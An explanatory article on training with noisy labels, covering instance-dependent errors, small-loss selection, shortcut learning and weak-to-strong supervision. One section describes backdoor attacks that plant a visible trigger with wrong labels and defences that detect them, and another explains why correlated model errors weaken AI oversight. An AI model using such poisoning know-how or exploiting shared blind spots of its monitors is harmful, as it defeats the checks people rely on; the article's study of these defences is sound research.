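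Label errors can cause trouble even when they are in the minority. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, show how uneven noise changes the weight of examples under peer loss, a loss function designed for noisy labels. With two classes, a group of examples is weighted in proportion to one minus the sum of its two flip rates. If labels flip 10 per cent of the time in each direction, the weight is 0.8, and if they flip 30 per cent of the time, it is 0.4. Training with peer loss therefore already gives less influence to difficult examples, whose labels flip more often, and dropping them altogether can distort what the network learns about the data.

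Even perfect selection would not fully solve this problem. Chen and colleagues point out that if errors occur at random within a class, the clean examples still cover every kind of input in that class, but they may not if errors depend on the input. If every side view of a Civic were labelled "Accord", a perfect selector would leave the network with no side views of Civics.

### How early do networks fit these errors?

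Chen and colleagues tested this with artificial errors designed to resemble human ones. They trained a network on clean labels and averaged its predictions over all epochs. They then took the examples for which some wrong class had the highest average probability and changed their labels to that class. At the same noise rate, new networks reached higher training accuracy with these labels than with symmetric noise, so these errors were easier to fit.

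The order of learning was still visible, but less pronounced. Test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted all the labels, but the peak was lower than under symmetric noise and the later fall was smaller. On MNIST, test accuracy began to fall very early in training. The noise is harsher than most human error in one respect, because it mislabels all of the examples with the highest scores, whereas people usually get some difficult items right. The network therefore has few clean labels to learn from in the affected regions.

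Wei and colleagues tested real human errors on CIFAR-10N. They compared the workers' labels with artificial labels drawn from the same transition matrix, so the two sets differed only in how the labels depended on individual pictures. They counted an example as memorized once the network gave any class a probability above 0.95, and sorted examples by whether the label was clean or wrong. Networks memorized the workers' labels more easily than the artificial ones. The noisiest version of CIFAR-10N uses a wrong label whenever at least one of an image's three workers gave one, which makes 40.21 per cent of the labels wrong. Ordinary training on this version gave a test accuracy of 77.69 per cent, compared with 86.69 per cent for the matching artificial labels. On CIFAR-100N the gap was only 1.2 points.

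Pan and colleagues found that, on average, gradients on CIFAR-10N still favoured the true class early in training, but that average could include groups like the side views, for which they did not. Fan and Li found in 2026 that about a quarter of the CIFAR-100N examples that looked clean by their loss had wrong labels, which suggests that there are many such groups.

Jiang and colleagues go further and suggest that networks "may not learn patterns first" when the errors come from web searches. They took two carefully labelled datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car), and replaced between 5 and 80 per cent of the images with wrong results from image searches, such as a fly labelled "ladybug". Three to five people checked each web image, so the noise rate was known. Jiang and colleagues also made versions with symmetric noise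 at the same rates for comparison.

Jiang and colleagues judged the order of learning by how far validation accuracy fell from its peak to the end of training. The table gives peak and final accuracy at a 40 per cent noise rate for networks they fine-tuned from versions already trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Symmetric noise | Web noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 81.6% → 61.0% | 80.7% → 74.0% |
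| Stanford Cars | 69.3% → 56.8% | 82.2% → 81.4% |

The fall was much smaller under web noise, and it almost disappeared on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues argue that a large fall indicates the network found good patterns before it memorized the errors, so a small fall suggests it did not.

This inference is doubtful, because the size of the fall also depends on how much memorization harms accuracy. A network that memorizes a fly mislabelled as a ladybug may lose little accuracy on a test set that contains no flies. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks from random weights on Stanford Cars with 30 per cent symmetric noise, accuracy fell only from 62.7 to 62.6 per cent. The same inference would imply that networks don't learn patterns first on that dataset even under random noise.

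The network matters too. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that larger, deeper image networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting all the training labels, even under heavy noise. This is hard to reconcile with the 20-point fall on Mini-ImageNet, where Jiang and colleagues also used a large network. But the 2026 result is another reason not to infer the order of learning from the fall alone. Measuring the order directly requires tracking clean and mislabelled examples separately, as Wei and colleagues did.

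The two studies also seem to disagree about how harmful natural errors are. Wei and colleagues found human errors more harmful than artificial ones, while Jiang and colleagues found web errors less harmful. But their artificial labels differed. Those for CIFAR-10N already contained the workers' confusions between classes, whereas Jiang and colleagues used symmetric noise. Every mislabelled image in CIFAR-10N also belongs to one of the other nine classes, so learning a wrong label for a truck directly damages the network's ability to recognize trucks.

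### What noisy labels alone cannot settle

When labelling errors depend on the input, collecting more labels of the same kind may not help. Im and Grigas (2023) prove this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* by constructing two situations that have different true answers but identical noisy labels.

Imagine an examiner who passes half of all borderline answers. It could be that two thirds of them deserve to pass, and the examiner wrongly fails a quarter of those. Or it could be that one third deserve to pass, and the examiner wrongly passes a quarter of the rest. Either way, half of the borderline answers get a pass:

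$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12.$$

The best prediction for a borderline answer is "pass" in one case and "fail" in the other. A student who sees only the examiner's marks cannot tell the two cases apart, however many marks there are. Small-loss selection would not help, because the network's losses also depend only on the answers and their marks.

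Suppose the two flip rates sum to at most ρ for every input, where ρ is below 1. Im and Grigas show that for every learning method there is some situation in which its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least ρ/16. In the example ρ is at least 0.25, so the excess can be at least about 1.6 percentage points. The result holds even if the true label is certain for some inputs, which would be enough to work out the noise rates if errors depended only on the class.

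Im and Grigas cite a proof by Menon and colleagues (2018) that learning remains possible when label errors depend on the input, provided that, for any given input, both true labels are equally likely to flip. As long as that probability is below one half, the more likely label for each input stays the same. The borderline answers are different because the examiner errs in only one direction, and we can't tell which from the marks. Finding out requires either some clean labels or an assumption about how the examiner errs. The clean-first assumption is one example, and noisy labels alone can't confirm it.

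### Selection still often beats ordinary training

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real datasets may be much easier. Im and Grigas also prove that, given enough data, simply choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ. They conclude that no method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions. But 3ρ is 48 times ρ/16, so there is still plenty of room for improvement in practice.

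On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, Wei and colleagues found that selection helped at every noise rate they tested. The table gives test accuracy.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.03% | 87.77% | 91.20% | 95.01% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.23% | 85.02% | 90.33% | 95.16% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 40.21% | 77.69% | 83.83% | 92.56% |
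| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 55.50% | 60.37% | 71.13% |

Co-teaching scored about six points above ordinary training on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, but about one point below it on artificial labels with the same transition matrix. So selection was more useful on the human errors, even though they should be harder to detect. One possible reason is that the human errors harmed ordinary training more, which left more to recover. Pan and colleagues measured a similar gain, but Fan and Li measured a loss.

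DivideMix did far better than co-teaching, but not only because of selection. It also uses two networks, stronger data augmentation and the rejected images. It beat ordinary training by about 2.5 points even with clean CIFAR-10 labels. With clean CIFAR-100 labels its advantage was only 0.2 points, so most of its gain of more than 15 points on CIFAR-100N probably came from handling wrong labels better.

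The gains are smaller on web data. On Clothing1M, Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.15 per cent for co-teaching and 69.07 per cent for ordinary training. They used clean validation data to choose the best version of each network, so ordinary training also benefited from early stopping. On their own artificial errors, they compared the methods at the last epoch instead. At a noise rate of 40 per cent, co-teaching scored 79.30 per cent against 65.83 for ordinary training on MNIST, and 78.72 against 75.68 on CIFAR-10.

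Jiang and colleagues tested a simple version of MentorNet, which keeps only examples with a loss below a threshold, on Mini-ImageNet with 40 per cent web noise. With pretrained networks, it raised peak accuracy only from 80.7 to 81.9 per cent, but final accuracy from 74.0 to 80.2 per cent. Most of the gain in final accuracy came from preventing the decline late in training, which stopping training at the right epoch would also have avoided.

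## What happens when the errors follow a simple, consistent and conspicuous rule?

Crowd workers' errors are only partly predictable, which helps to explain why small-loss selection still works on many of their labels. By contrast, an examiner who passes every long answer makes completely predictable errors. Networks more readily learn patterns that are simple, frequent and strongly expressed in the input, whether or not they are true, and a labeller's rule may be simpler than the truth.

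People who compare answers from language models tend to choose the longer one, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) documents from several collections of human judgements. Developers use such judgements to train preference models, which predict the answer a person would choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured verbose answers 60.1 per cent of the time and structured ones, such as lists, 89.5 per cent of the time, and traces these biases to the training data. Choosing the longer answer is not always a mistake, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing answer lengths in the training data more than doubled the failure rate on such questions.

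### One step of training

A small model shows when a small-loss filter fails to remove the examiner's errors. Let the true label y be +1 for an exam answer that deserves to pass and −1 for one that deserves to fail, with equal numbers of each. Each answer has two features. Feature 1 is a·y, so its sign always gives the true label. Feature 2 is b for long answers and 0 for the rest. One answer in five is long, and length is unrelated to quality. The examiner marks every long answer +1 and every other answer correctly. Half of the long answers deserve to fail, so 10 per cent of the examiner's labels are wrong.

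The model is a logistic classifier without an intercept. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−ỹs)), where ỹ is the examiner's mark. Both weights start at zero. In units of half the step size, one gradient step over all the data gives

$$w_1=\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\,x_1]=(0.9-0.1)\,a=0.8a,\qquad w_2=\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\,x_2]=0.2b.$$

The wrong labels cancel part of the weight on feature 1, as random errors would, but they cancel none of the weight on length, because every long answer has the same mark.

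The margin of an example is ỹs. It is positive when the prediction agrees with the given label, and a larger margin means a lower loss. The last three columns of the table are in units of a².

| Group | Share of data | Margin | b = a | b = 2.5a | b = 3a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clean label | 80% | 0.8a² | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long, clean label | 10% | 0.2b² + 0.8a² | 1.0 | 2.05 | 2.6 |
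| Long, wrong label | 10% | 0.2b² − 0.8a² | −0.6 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

At b = a, the wrong labels have the highest loss, and dropping the worst-fitted 10 per cent removes exactly the errors.

Once b exceeds 2a, the model passes every long answer, so it reproduces all of the examiner's errors after a single step. Selection still works for a while, because the wrong labels have a higher loss than the short answers. At b = 2.5a, the filter removes all the errors. A new model that takes its first step on the remaining data gets the weights a and b/9. Its score for a long answer that deserves to fail is −a² + b²/9, or about −0.31a², so it correctly fails an answer that the first model passed.

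Once b is more than about 2.83a, 0.2b² − 0.8a² exceeds 0.8a², and the errors have a lower loss than the short answers. At b = 3a, the filter drops an eighth of the short answers, all of them clean, and keeps every error. Of 100 answers, it keeps 90, ten of which have wrong labels, so label precision falls from 90 to 88.9 per cent. Dropping answers at random would have left precision at 90 per cent on average.

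Suppose instead that 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random. The weight on feature 1 is still 0.8a, but half the labels on long answers are now +1 and half are −1, so with enough data the weight on length is zero, whatever the size of b. Clean examples then have a margin of 0.8a² and mislabelled ones −0.8a², so the filter removes exactly the errors.

Both cases have the same noise rate, and the transition matrix seems to offer the same guarantee in both. The examiner correctly marks all the answers that deserve to pass and 80 per cent of those that deserve to fail, which satisfies the condition in the proof by Gui and colleagues. But the proof does not apply, because the errors depend on the input. Ranking the examples class by class, as Gui and colleagues recommend, would not help at b = 3a either, because the short answers still have the highest loss among those marked +1.

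All of this concerns the first step. With more steps, the model can fit all of the examiner's marks for any b above zero by putting enough weight on length. The size of the cue therefore determines only how early the model fits the errors.

### Simplicity, consistency and salience

The example makes it possible to separate several properties of a labeller's rule. Let f be the share of items with the cue, and q the share of those items that the labeller marks by the rule, with correct marks on the rest. The same calculation gives weights of (1 − fq)a and fq·b. The errors have a lower loss than the uncued items once

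$$\frac{b}{a}>\sqrt{\frac{2\,(1-fq)}{fq}}.$$

Consistency, q, is how reliably the labeller follows the rule. If the examiner applies the rule to only half of the long answers, 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the threshold rises from 2.83 to about 4.24.

However, an inconsistent examiner causes trouble before that threshold. Such an examiner gives some long answers an honest fail, and a model with a growing weight on length fits these worst. Their loss is higher than that of the errors once b exceeds 3a. At b = 3.5a, the margin is about −0.33a² for the honest fails, 0.33a² for the errors and 0.9a² for the short answers. A filter that drops 5 per cent of the data, the true noise rate, removes all the honest fails and none of the errors, so every long answer that remains has a pass, even though the examiner followed the rule only half the time.

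A stricter filter that drops 10 per cent removes the correctly labelled fails along with the errors. Label precision is then 100 per cent, but the model has no failed long answer left to learn from.

Frequency, f, is a factor in the same product. If the examiner never broke the rule, the cue would need to be 1.73 times as large as the true feature when 40 per cent of the answers were long, and 9.9 times as large when 2 per cent were.

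Salience is b/a, the strength of the cue in the input relative to that of the feature that gives the true answer. It affects the score twice, because a larger feature receives a larger weight and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature. Doubling b therefore adds as much to the score of a long answer as quadrupling the share of long answers.

A rule is simple if the model needs little computation to detect where it applies. The length rule used a single feature. Suppose the examiner instead passes answers that are either long and handwritten or short and typed, with length and handwriting given to the model as two features of size ±b. Neither feature predicts the mark by itself, so both weights stay at zero and the filter removes the errors, however large b is. A network with a hidden layer could learn this rule, though it would need more training, so whether a rule is simple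 depends on the learner as well as the rule.

### What networks do when two patterns compete

In shortcut learning, a network predicts its training labels from an easy but unintended feature, such as the background of a photograph. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Most experiments on shortcut learning use correct labels, so they do not test wrong labels directly, but they show which pattern a network learns when more than one would fit.

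Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative ones on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands. To find out which features a trained network uses, they shuffle one feature's values among the examples and check whether the predictions change.

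In one dataset, every image in the first class shows a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and every image in the second shows a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four kinds of large image network reached 100 per cent accuracy, and shuffling the photographs did not change their output. The networks had not used the vehicles at all, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell them apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy. In artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly, the network again used only the simple feature.

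In another test, the networks preferred the simple feature even though it could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each of several seven-band features could predict all of them. The networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new data, but only about 50 per cent after Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. They scored 98.4 to 99.9 per cent on their training data, so they had evidently memorized most of the exceptions to the simple feature one by one instead of using a feature that could predict them all. Every label in this dataset was correct, but a small-loss filter would presumably have rejected the exceptions first.

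Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to make the contrast between features extreme, and real tasks are rarely so clear-cut. Within that setting, though, the result held across network designs and optimizers. It also held with dropout, which had hindered memorization of random labels in Arpit and colleagues' experiments.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) vary a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is the share of examples for which the feature gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers raise availability by amplifying the feature, which makes it more salient, or lower it by passing the feature through extra layers of a random network, which makes it less simple.

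Each of their artificial datasets had a core feature that predicted 90 per cent of the labels and a shortcut feature that predicted no more than that. When the two were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This preference was stronger in deeper networks. The pattern also appeared in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, although the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better.

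For a wide network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with how well it predicts the labels. A feature that predicts 90 per cent of the labels has μ = 1.28, and one that predicts 85 per cent has μ = 1.04. The network should therefore favour the less accurate feature once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. The rule predicts which feature the network favours, but not how strongly. In their experiment on depth, they amplified an 85 per cent feature by a factor of 64 to produce a clear effect.

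They also prove that linear networks have no such preference, and their trained linear models showed almost none. The examiner example is consistent with this, although it uses a linear model, because it describes only the first step of training. In a linear model, salience affects how quickly a feature's influence grows. In networks with hidden layers, it also affects what the network relies on at the end of training, so training for longer would not necessarily remove a labeller's rule that the network had learned early.

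More natural pictures gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained a network to classify birds, using data in which the type of bird predicted 99 per cent of the labels. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for a statistically ideal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

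### When the early examples are the misleading ones

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tracked the losses of examples that agree with a shortcut and examples that contradict it. In one of their datasets, made of coloured MNIST digits, each digit has a typical colour. If most sevens are red, a red seven agrees with the shortcut and a green seven contradicts it, although both are correctly labelled.

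In the datasets behind the following table, 99 per cent of the training images agreed with the shortcut. Nam and colleagues then swapped the task and the shortcut, so the network had to name the digit in one case and the colour in the other. For the second dataset, they added corruptions such as blur to CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured accuracy on test images in which the two attributes were unrelated.

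| Task | Shortcut | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

Colour and digit predict each other equally reliably, so consistency cannot explain the difference. A shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the task. In those cases, the loss on images that agreed with the shortcut quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and fell only later. When the shortcut was harder to learn than the task, the two groups had almost the same loss throughout training.

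Nam and colleagues connect this with the work of Arpit and colleagues, since in both cases the network first learns what is easy. But small-loss selection keeps the examples that a network fits early, whereas Nam and colleagues' method gives the most weight to those that the network fails to fit.

The method trains two networks. One deliberately learns the shortcut. Its loss function multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability of the given label and q is a setting between 0 and 1, so the network learns mostly from examples that it already fits. The other network learns from every example with the weight

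$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where ℓ_B is the loss under the biased network and ℓ_D the loss under the second one. If a green seven has losses of 3 and 1, its weight is 0.75. A red seven with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 has a weight of only 0.09.

On coloured digits with 99.5 per cent of the training images following the shortcut, this raised accuracy from 35.34 to 63.39 per cent. The improvement depended on the emphasis on well-fitted examples. With 99 per cent of the images following the shortcut, accuracy was 74.01 per cent with that emphasis and 49.90 per cent without it, about the same as for ordinary training. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed that loss function in 2018 to protect networks from wrong labels, but here its preference for examples that are easy to fit is used to make a network as biased as possible.

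The two kinds of method interfere with each other when a dataset has both problems, because a high loss alone can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a clean one that contradicts the shortcut. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) added symmetric noise to coloured digits and other biased datasets. Co-teaching, DivideMix and similar methods removed nearly all of the wrong labels, but they also discarded the clean examples that contradicted the shortcut. Debiasing methods like that of Nam and colleagues emphasized the wrong labels and often did worse than ordinary training.

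Ahn and Yun avoid this by first looking for examples on which a biased network is uncertain, which they measure without using the given labels. They train on these examples more often and only then apply a method for wrong labels. With 1 per cent of the digits contradicting the shortcut and 10 per cent label noise, accuracy rose from 39.24 to 91.81 per cent. The noise was random, however, so the result does not show that the method would catch errors that follow a rule.

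### Wrong labels with a visible mark

Backdoor attacks directly test what happens when wrong labels follow a simple rule. An attacker adds a mark, such as a small checkerboard, to some of the training images and labels all of the marked images as one class. The trained network then predicts that class for any image with the mark. In terms of the examiner example, the rule is perfectly consistent, and the attacker can make the cue as conspicuous as necessary.

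In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues applied nine such attacks to 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images. In every case the average loss fell much faster on the attacker's examples than on the clean ones. The loss on the attacker's examples was almost zero after two epochs for six of the attacks, including all four of the simpler ones that put wrong labels on marked images. It fell faster when the attack was stronger and when a larger share of the images was marked.

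Li and colleagues therefore treat a low loss early in training as a sign of a bad example. Their method isolates the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest losses and trains the network to unlearn them. They warn that deleting low-loss examples after a few epochs would not be sufficient. Although the average loss of the marked examples is low, some have a high loss, and a few dozen of these can be enough for certain attacks to succeed. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples have a low loss too.

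*BackdoorBench* (2024), a larger comparison of attacks and defences, confirms that networks usually fit the marked examples faster. The exception was BadNets, one of the earliest and simplest attacks. Its marked examples sometimes had losses no lower than those of the clean ones, even though the attack worked. So a network can learn a labeller's rule very well without the examples that follow it having unusually low or high losses. Backdoor marks are also artificial. A labeller's preference for long answers is less consistent and much less sharply defined than an attacker's patch, so a network would probably learn it more slowly.

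### Why a second network shares the error

Co-teaching relies on two networks making different mistakes, but in the examiner example they make the same ones. Two models that start from slightly different small weights move in almost the same direction at the first step, because they are trained on the same marks. At b = 3a, each model selects all the errors and passes them to the other.

Large networks with random starting weights differ more than that, but they learn real data in much the same order. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) trained 27 copies of an image network on ImageNet and recorded which images each copy classified correctly after every epoch. Early in training, most images were misclassified by nearly all the copies, and a small group was classified correctly by nearly all of them. As training continued, images moved from the first group to the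 second. Even when the copies misclassified an image, they tended to choose the same wrong class.

Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early networks learned it. The scores from two groups of networks had a correlation of 0.99 when the networks shared a design, and between 0.87 and 0.97 when the designs differed. The learning order stayed nearly the same when networks trained on separate parts of the data, so giving each network its own share of the examiner's marks would probably not help.

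When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, the networks could still memorize the training set, but no longer in the same order as each other. This supports the original case for co-teaching under random noise, but suggests why the method would fail on systematic errors. A network learns a labeller's rule as it learns any other shared pattern, so two networks should learn it at about the same time. This is an inference, because the experiments did not include systematic errors.

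Shah and colleagues found in their experiments that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature, so combining predictions did not remove the bias either.

Even quite different language models make correlated errors, so using two of them is a weaker safeguard than it would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

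In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Part of that shortfall must come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones, but a vote also cannot correct an error that most voters share.

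Models' errors are still correlated when their answers are read from their internal activity. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares the written answers of 15 models with the results of probes, small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers. These correlations are moderate, so a second model can still catch many of the first one's errors. However, they describe finished models, not the order in which models learn, and two models are most likely to share an error when a wrong label follows a conspicuous rule.

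### False rules in language models

Language models can also treat a false rule much as they treat a true one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions for each type of problem.

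He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the combined probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it modestly more, 59.0 per cent, when the errors were random. When they followed a rule, the share was no higher than half, at 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when the solutions were equally long.

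The preference looks much larger if one compares the correct solution with only the wrong solution that appeared in training. The correct solution's share is then 77.6 per cent, because the model spreads the rest of its probability over many possible errors. Symmetric noise helps the true class in the same way.

Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, and kept the set of possible errors fixed but varied how one was chosen. When the error was chosen at random, the correct solution had a share of about 55 to 57 per cent. When the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a rule the models could learn, the share fell to about 43 to 45 per cent. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one in the data, and the lower share may reflect less confidence in the correct solution rather than a preference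 for the error.

In one exception, models preferred the truth to a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, by 55.6 to 44.4 per cent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Half of the solutions in his main experiments were wrong, so correct solutions did not outnumber wrong ones, unlike in most datasets with noisy labels. When he made the false rule more common than the truth, by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs.

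A consistent rule can still be hard to learn. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three language models, with four to eight billion parameters, the mistakes that school pupils make in algebra. They first trained each model to solve at least 90 per cent of the problems correctly, then fine-tuned it on solutions that all contained a particular misconception. One such misconception is to multiply only the second term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 4) = 24 into 2x + 12 = 24 and gives x = 6 instead of the correct x = 2.

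When the training data contained only the final answers, the models did not learn the misconceptions. They gave the answer the misconception predicts on fewer than 30 per cent of new problems, and for several misconceptions on fewer than 1 per cent. For a single misconception, the rate stayed at about 15 to 25 per cent even as the number of examples rose to 1,600. When the data also included each step of the wrong working, the models could learn the same misconceptions and apply them more than 90 per cent of the time.

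The researchers explain that a final answer does not show where the error enters the solution. The rule is simple for someone who sees the line where it changes the equation. It is much more complicated when the model must go directly from the equation to "x = 6", because the model has to work out the remaining steps without writing them down. A rule based on length requires no such work. An examiner who misunderstands a step in an argument but records only pass or fail may therefore be much harder to imitate than one who passes long answers.

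This is evidence against the idea that consistency alone makes errors easy to learn, but it is weaker evidence about small-loss selection. Liu and colleagues measured answers to new problems, not losses on training examples, and they did not test whether models learn correct labels first when the data contain both correct and incorrect ones. Their models had also just learned to solve the problems correctly, which may have made a contrary rule harder to learn from answers alone.

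When the steps were included, models trained on a single misconception began to make mistakes on other types of equation that they had previously solved. Adding correct solutions to the training data, in some cases only a quarter as many as the wrong ones, largely prevented this, and the models still applied the misconception to the problems it was meant for. Training on ten misconceptions at once did not cause the same damage, and accuracy on problems that the models had to solve correctly rose from 93 to 98 per cent. The researchers suggest that the variety of errors helped the models to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, whereas a model that sees one error over and over has nothing to compare it with.

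## Do strong language models pick up a weak supervisor's errors early or late?

A language model can also learn wrong labels from a weaker model. These errors are partly systematic, because they are concentrated in the kinds of question that are hard for the weaker model, but they rarely follow a rule as plain as the examiner's. In the main experiments on this problem, large models learned the task first and the weaker model's errors later, though often still within the first pass through the data. They learned the errors much sooner when something in the input revealed them.

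### Weak supervisors and strong students

People train language models partly by judging their answers. If models become much more capable than people at some task, those judgements will often be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by analogy, with a small model in the role of the person and a large model in the role of the superhuman system. The procedure has three steps:

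1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with true labels, and let it label the other half.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

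If the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor on every question would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher PGR because the student has already learned much in pretraining. It may only need the labels to identify the task, which it can then do better than the supervisor.

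The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The tasks were 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer). On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1. These figures date from 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

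### Accuracy that rises and then falls

When the supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on the true labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

A student sees each example only once in the first epoch, so the fall in accuracy probably comes from patterns in the supervisor's errors that carry over from one example to the next. In the MNIST experiments, by contrast, networks memorized wrong labels after seeing them many times.

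Agreement on test questions supports this explanation. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisor on noticeably more questions than the supervisor got right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 per cent of the test questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent. Even if the student agrees with every correct answer, it must also repeat the supervisor's errors on 10 per cent of the questions, which is a third of the supervisor's errors. The student never saw the supervisor's labels for these questions, so it can't have memorized them.

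Burns and colleagues measured how much the student would gain if training stopped when it performed best on the true labels. They call this cheating, since a real user would not have those labels. It raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with stopping based on the supervisor's labels. Stopping based on the supervisor's labels therefore gave only about a third of the possible gain on those tasks, presumably because the student scores higher on a validation set with those labels when it copies the supervisor's errors.

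These gains are smaller than they may sound. If the ceiling is 20 percentage points above the supervisor, a PGR of 0.10 equals two points of accuracy. The best moment also looks slightly better than it was, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance.

Strong models pick up a weak supervisor's errors late, as the clean-first assumption predicts, at least when the gap in capability between the two is large. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiments tracked test accuracy and agreement with the supervisor, and did not test whether the examples with low loss were the ones the supervisor had labelled correctly.

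### The confidence loss

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was to let the student disagree with its supervisor. Let f(x) be the probability of "yes" according to the student and f_w(x) the probability according to the supervisor. The confidence loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The method sets t so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is only practical when there are few classes and their sizes are known.

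This is the same as training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, the student's rounded answer is 1, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so the student trains towards "yes" although the supervisor's label is close to "no".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small. Students trained with it also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using true labels instead of the supervisor's to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 0.15 with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

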